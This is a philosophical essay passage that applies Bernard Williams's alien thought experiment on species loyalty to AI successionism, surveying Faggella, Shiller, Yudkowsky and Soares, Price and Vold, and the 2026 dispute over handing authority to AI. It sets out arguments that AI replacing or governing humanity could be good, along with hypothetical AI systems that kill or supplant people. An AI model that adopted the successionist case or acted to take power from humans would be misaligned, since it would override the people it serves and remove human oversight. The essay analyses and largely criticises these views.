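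Grau's complaint is fair. Suppose the aliens offer to spare one woman who has no family and remove everybody else. She has little to gain by resisting, but she might well join the resisters, and would hardly think of herself as a deserter. Savulescu says that self-interest gives weight to whatever people care about, so he could reply that she is defending something she values. But that something is humanity, which Williams had already said people value.

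Elsewhere Savulescu comes close to the collaborators' position. He holds that moral status comes in degrees and that smarter people have more of a right to live. He also writes that we "might have reason to save or create such vastly superior lives" instead of continuing the human line.

### How strong is the tie?

McMahan accepts that special relationships can give people moral reasons. But he objects, in his memoir of Williams, that these relationships strengthen reasons to help far more than reasons not to harm. A father has a much stronger reason to protect his own child than a stranger, but his reason not to kill the stranger is about as strong as his reason not to kill his child.

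McMahan applies this to a human being whose mental capacities and potential are no greater than an animal's. If belonging to the same species is a significant relationship, we may have a stronger reason to help this person than to help the animal. But our reason not to torment or kill him would not be much weaker if he belonged to another species. So loyalty to humans does little to justify harming animals.

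McMahan also thinks that shared species membership is a weak relationship. An individual has hardly more reason to help an unknown fellow citizen than an unknown foreigner, and he groups shared species with shared race, at the opposite end of the scale from the relationship between parent and child.

His point about harm is convincing, and it limits what both sides in the story may do. Resisters can't justify attacking harmless aliens by saying they aren't human, and our being a different species doesn't weaken the aliens' reason not to kill us.

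The claim that the relationship is weak is a less serious objection to Williams, because McMahan measures its strength by what one individual owes another. A Basque doctor may treat Basque and Spanish patients alike and still care a great deal whether the Basques survive as a people. Someone could likewise do little extra for a human stranger but care very much whether humanity continues.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, look for a better basis for Williams's idea, although Savulescu is one of his main critics. If two strangers are drowning on one side of a pier and your brother on the other, you may save your brother, but you may not save one stranger over two because he is of your own race or sex. They conclude that a relationship justifies partiality only if it is valuable in itself. They suggest that humans might have such a relationship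 with each other, because only humans took part in the biological and cultural history through which our species developed the capacities that make us persons.

They test this by imagining a burning building with a benevolent extra-terrestrial, who is also a person, in one room. If the other room contains a permanently unconscious human, they think you must save the extra-terrestrial. If it contains a human person, they find it plausible that you may save the human. Partiality for humanity applies only after we have met our stricter duties to persons, so it works much like a tie-breaker. It presumably couldn't justify saving one human instead of two extra-terrestrials, though in the pier example, being someone's brother was enough to outweigh two strangers.

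Pugh and his co-authors are concerned in practice with human enhancement, the use of technology to make people cleverer, longer-lived or morally better. Williams warns at the end of his essay that hopes of improving humanity can lie close to self-hatred, particularly when people want to justify every aspect of human life before "a higher court". Pugh and his co-authors reply that wanting to improve ourselves need not mean hating what we are. They allow that we may have some reason to keep features that came out of our shared history, even if we could replace them with better ones. But they conclude that this reason "can at most only set limits on enhancement", because protecting persons comes first. For example, if moral enhancement were the only way to stop a small group from destroying humanity, partiality could not rule it out. Partiality doesn't count against longer lives either, since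 ageing destroys capacities that we value.

Pugh and colleagues present this defence as a sketch, and admit that if it fails, partiality for humanity may be no better than racism. Even if it succeeds, it supports the resisters much less than Williams's language of loyalty suggests.

### Resisting without loyalty

Williams leaves the collaborators with a choice between siding with humanity and following universal principles that might condemn it. A non-utilitarian could reject that choice and say that nobody may kill innocent individuals of any species to improve the universe. In The New York Review of Books, Nagel sketches a morality that combines impartiality with "respect for each individual's inviolability and personal autonomy". He is not writing about the aliens, but his sketch is easy to apply to them. Killing a child because her species is beyond reform would violate her rights. The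 managers would presumably also violate people's autonomy by altering their minds without consent.

A resister who takes this view can also answer the charge of self-serving prejudice by reversing the roles and asking whether humans would be entitled to wipe out a peaceful alien species because their part of the galaxy would be better without it. If she thinks not, her objection doesn't depend on which side she is on. Williams leaves room for this reply when he says that those who believe in universal principles need not agree with the aliens, but he doesn't explore it. Singer would reject it, since he regards the rule against murder as very useful but not as a basic moral truth. But that disagreement is about utilitarianism, and a believer in rights can take part in it without any loyalty to the human species.

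However, an appeal to rights doesn't fully support the resisters. The aliens might say they were defending others, such as animals in factory farms, against us, and many people who believe in rights accept some use of force to protect victims. But that defense could hardly justify killing newborn babies, who have harmed nobody.

A bigger gap is that Williams doesn't say how the aliens would remove us. Suppose they kill nobody and tamper with nobody's mind, but persuade every adult, by honest argument, not to have children. Humanity would then die out in little more than a century without anyone's rights being violated. A person who objected only to rights violations would have no complaint, but someone loyal to the species would still try to change people's minds.

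## The argument applied to AI successors

### From Larry Page to the successionists

At Elon Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to the digital life forms of the future. Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human," according to a Business Insider report that the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote a fuller account from The New York Times in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that account, Page expected that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win.

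Neither account mentions Williams, but Page was making Singer's charge of speciesism, and Musk gave roughly Williams's answer, except that Musk accepted the label. The future Page described is harsher than Williams's story, because the winner of a competition for resources need not be benevolent, or better than the loser at anything except competing. For example, grey squirrels have displaced red squirrels across most of England, but that doesn't show they deserved to.

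AI successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of life. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit describes ideologies that present this replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. He suggests that they appeal to people because the risks of AI are painful to think about. Even if people hold the view because it comforts them, it could still be true.

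The journalist Sigal Samuel attended a successionist gathering in New York in September 2025 and described it in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026). Its organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, wants people to build a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there, and Samuel concludes that the view isn't fringe. Attendance is weak evidence of agreement, though, since one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, came to say that AI should remain a tool. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, describes a Wall Street Journal essay that calls similar people "cheerful apocalyptics".

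Few people seem to have applied Williams's essay directly to AI. Patrone uses it against transhumanists, but her subject is genetic enhancement. One direct link comes from an online discussion of whether digital beings should have rights. One participant worried that humans would immediately lose power if they had to share it with far more digital beings. Another replied that a world full of happy digital beings could still be a flourishing one, and quoted Singer's answer to Cowen about siding with the aliens. Most of the other arguments described here resemble Williams's without drawing on him.

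### AI that manages people

Williams's aliens manage humanity before they consider removing it. The Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold discuss AI in a similar managing role, without mentioning him. They point out that we want powerful machines to share our values but live up to them rather badly ourselves. We ignore the suffering of strangers and do terrible things to other sentient creatures. A powerful machine that behaved as we do would be dangerous, so we should want it to behave better.

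Price and Vold see two difficulties. People would have to tell the machine what to aim for, but they disagree about that. And if the machine succeeded, it might stop us doing things we now take for granted, such as favouring "our own tribes". They ask whether we want to live in "a well-curated moral zoo".

By "tribes", Price and Vold mean groups of humans. But a machine that had learned that all suffering matters might regard humanity as another tribe and, for example, close the factory farms. Grau would presumably welcome that, even though he sides with Williams. Price and Vold also note that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, as it was with slavery and child labour. So someone who resists the managers needs a better objection than that they restrict us. She might object to the specific restrictions, or to the managers being the ones who decide.

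Price and Vold close with Bertrand Russell's 1954 response to nuclear weapons, in which he urged his listeners to set aside tribal allegiances and think of themselves only as members of a biological species "whose disappearance none of us can desire". Williams disliked Russell's gloom about the cosmos, but Russell appeals here to something very like Williams's loyalty to the species. Price and Vold think AI will require us to go further and give machines moral authority, which would mean "a radical end to human exceptionalism".

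In November 2026 a public dispute broke out over how much authority people should give to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees at the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view compare it to giving up driving once driverless cars are statistically safer. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that we would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, rejected any "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

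Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he did not address his earlier remarks on the topic. Axios, which had published Mills's article, stood by it.

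Amodei's distinction works well for the car, because the passenger still chooses where to go. It works less well for Price and Vold's example of an AI that allocates resources in a health service, because whoever performs that task also decides which patients have to wait.

Amodei compared the question of government by AI to old arguments about autocracy. His objection doesn't depend on loyalty to the species, because someone who objects to human and artificial dictators for the same reason isn't favouring humans. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, told Axios that God gave dominion over the earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Moore was relying on the kind of special place in creation that Williams thought we could do without. Altman's remark is closer to Williams's view, since he sided with people and gave no further reason.

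### The case for replacement

Faggella told the symposium that we could tie our moral aspirations to "23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions". He described consciousness as a flame and humanity as the torch that now carries it. If AI could spread that flame much further and experience bliss beyond anything we can imagine, he thought we should consider letting it. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived. He reasoned that the human spirit would in some sense live on because AI has learned from human writing, and "on the cosmic level" he was okay with that. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement to speed up AI development, says he has faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems.

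Williams's attack on absolute importance applies better to people who favor AI successors than to Singer, who uses "the point of view of the universe" as a metaphor. If the universe has no preferences, it favors neither AI successors nor human beings. Faggella, like Savulescu, assumes in his remark about chromosomes that people who care about human beings care about human genes.

Samuel replies in Vox that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". This is very close to Williams's claim that human beings are more important to us, though she presents it as her own view. It has the same limitation, since Faggella could drop the talk of the cosmos and say that he values conscious bliss wherever it occurs, and an AI that valued its own existence would also be valuable to someone. But Samuel doesn't want to preserve humans exactly as they are. She points out that our species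 has always changed, as when farming altered our diet and reshaped our jaws, and she wants a humanism that gives us a way to decide which further changes to accept.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI through rewards, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed us all. In remarks that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, he called it "kind of arrogant" to think that our form of life should last forever. But we can want humanity to survive without thinking it the best form of life, just as a woman can want her family to survive without thinking it the best family.

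The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* makes a more careful case that doesn't depend on a cosmic viewpoint. Shiller assumes that we will be able to build minds like ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, but without our cruelty and physical decay. His argument starts from climate change. Most people think it wrong to gain a little for ourselves by leaving future generations with much worse lives. Yet the people who suffer from a warmer climate might never have been born if we had chosen differently, so we haven't made them worse off than they would have been. Shiller infers that we should choose a future with more well-being over one with less.

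In that case, he argues, we should also make future generations much better off when doing so would require little sacrifice from us. Artificial beings could have much better lives than humans while using the same land, energy and materials. So once we can create them, he thinks, we should engineer our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

Shiller doesn't want to force anyone, and he allows that people may have a right to choose natural children. Each human generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. His proposal is therefore a real example of the peaceful extinction that an appeal to rights can't rule out.

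The argument works only if we would lose little. Shiller considers whether the last humans would be lonely, but someone loyal to the species would count the end of humanity as a heavy loss in itself. The last speakers of a dying language may feel a similar loss, however well their grandchildren do in another language. Shiller calls our attachment to humanity understandable but thinks it has no weighty justification. Williams could ask him why well-being should matter more than humanity, when people value both.

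An argument of this kind can also give readers a reason to reject its premises. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review that examines the philosopher Jonathan Birch's principles for protecting sentient beings, observes that some ethical principles would require the "radical deprioritization" of humanity. The review does not take sides between readers who may accept that result and those more committed to humanity, who may find it absurd enough to reject the principles.

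### Opposing replacement without species loyalty

Yudkowsky and Soares oppose replacement even though they care about minds of any kind. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* they say they want humanity to build superintelligent AI one day, and would welcome a future full of strange civilisations. But they expect the AI that companies are likely to build soon to kill everyone and leave little of value behind. That AI might not be conscious, and even if it were, they think it would probably not want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. Most possible minds don't care about variety or about other points of view, so people who care about these things shouldn't give such a mind absolute power.

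Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI burns every human for fuel, destroys young civilisations around other stars, and fills galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are all different, which makes the result very complex, but nobody is there to watch them. Someone who valued complexity or intelligence in the abstract might have to call this a success. Yudkowsky and Soares call such a future a wasteland, a judgement that doesn't require favouring humans over any other beings.

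Much of their case depends on the prediction that the new minds would not be happy, varied and kind. If that prediction were wrong, they would still object to killing people, which they say would be "a grotesque tragedy in its own right", but they would have less to say against Shiller's gradual and voluntary replacement. They hope for a future in which humans or their descendants live alongside new kinds of minds, but they don't explain what would be wrong with one in which humans had chosen to die out. Williams's loyalty to the species would at least give a reason to object to that future.

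Alexander could accept AI successors only if they were conscious, since he thinks the end of all consciousness might be a total loss. He would be more willing to accept them if they were distinct individuals and not a hive mind, and he hopes they would care about art, science and philosophy. He doesn't expect AI to meet these conditions by default.

Even if AI met them all, Alexander would still feel some resistance, which he explains with his own alien story. In his story, a fleet of advanced aliens, presumably conscious and with hopes like ours, is coming to kill us and take the earth's resources. He bets that even Page would fight for the humans. He doubts this is speciesism, just as it would be odd to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He thinks we would resist because the aliens would be violating our rights to life, liberty and property.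 He would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that didn't use force.

Alexander's aliens are closer to the invaders of *Independence Day*, whom Williams considered an easy case, than to benevolent managers. Alexander says that aliens who want to kill us are "not as superior to us as they think". In Williams's story, this would mean that truly benevolent aliens would never decide to kill us. A believer in rights can say that, but Singer can't, because he thinks killing us could be right if it prevented enough misery.

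### Is AI like the aliens?

Williams stipulates that the aliens are benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted, but the builders of an AI could be mistaken or deceived about whether it has these qualities. Suppose a utilitarian thinks that benevolent successors would make the future 20 per cent better than humans would, and that successors who only seemed benevolent would make it worthless. She should prefer the successors only if she is more than five-sixths sure that they are benevolent. Even then, she should probably wait if she can learn more by waiting. So someone could agree with Singer about the aliens and still resist any AI that people are likely to build soon.

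The aliens also arrive whether we want them or not, whereas people choose to build AI. A company that builds AI to replace humanity creates the other side itself, unlike humans who side with an invading fleet. Declining to build a successor is much easier to justify than fighting one, because it harms no existing AI, though Shiller would say that it gives up a better future.

Once such beings exist, their makers may owe them a great deal. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine a robot with a human level of intelligence and feeling that costs $10 a month to maintain. Its owner would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription, and says the robot should be grateful to have existed. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare the owner to parents who painlessly kill their nine-year-old to buy a boat. They think we would owe such a robot more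 than we normally owe a human stranger, because we made it and chose what it would be like.

Schwitzgebel and Garza think that giving weight to species as such fetishises it. But they think special relationships matter, and that the relationship between maker and creature counts in favour of AI. People who defend loyalty to humans by appealing to special relationships can't easily dismiss this one. It doesn't follow that we should let our creations replace us, just as parents who owe their children a good start in life don't have to die early so that the children can inherit.

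Some people would go further and call AI our descendant. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* argues that creating such beings could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. This is hard to fit into Williams's story, where the aliens have no connection with us. Williams used "human being" to mean an animal of a particular species, so an AI would not qualify, however much human writing it had learned from. Pugh and his co-authors base partiality on the shared history that made us persons, and an AI trained on the records of that history might have some claim to belong to it. But a library also preserves human culture, and nobody would regard it as a substitute for living people. Even if an AI were truly our descendant, it would have no right to kill us.

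Page hoped that humans and machines would merge, which might leave no sides to choose between. Williams notes in *The Human Prejudice* that human groups can blend by having children together, but that humans and aliens can't. Alexander doubts that we will merge with AI either. He says that for about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs playing alone, but that the human partner now adds nothing.

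The aliens in Williams's story also clearly have experiences, whereas people disagree about whether AI does or ever could. Shiller assumes that artificial minds can be conscious and admits that he can't properly defend this. The assumption is important to opponents of speciesism because Singer holds that only beings that can suffer or enjoy things have interests. If an AI feels nothing, then by Singer's principles replacing humanity with it would benefit nobody.

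An AI can also answer back, which Williams said no other creature on earth could do. Estrada (2020), in *Human supremacy as posthuman risk*, criticises AI policies that put humans first, including the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's proposal that robots should be slaves. He calls this attitude "human supremacy", a deliberately provocative analogy with white supremacy. An AI might be able to take part in political resistance without human help, which Estrada accepts an animal can't do, even though it can maul its captor.

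Williams described creatures that could reflect on reasons and be motivated by them, but an AI could produce an argument without having a stake in it. A company could train one AI to demand rights and another to say that it wants none, and we would learn little from either statement about what the AI wanted, if it wanted anything. But if an AI could reason about its own situation and care about the outcome, Williams's contrast between animals and oppressed humans would no longer help us. Anyone who thought the only question was how "we" should treat "them" would be making the same mistake as the white man in Williams's example.
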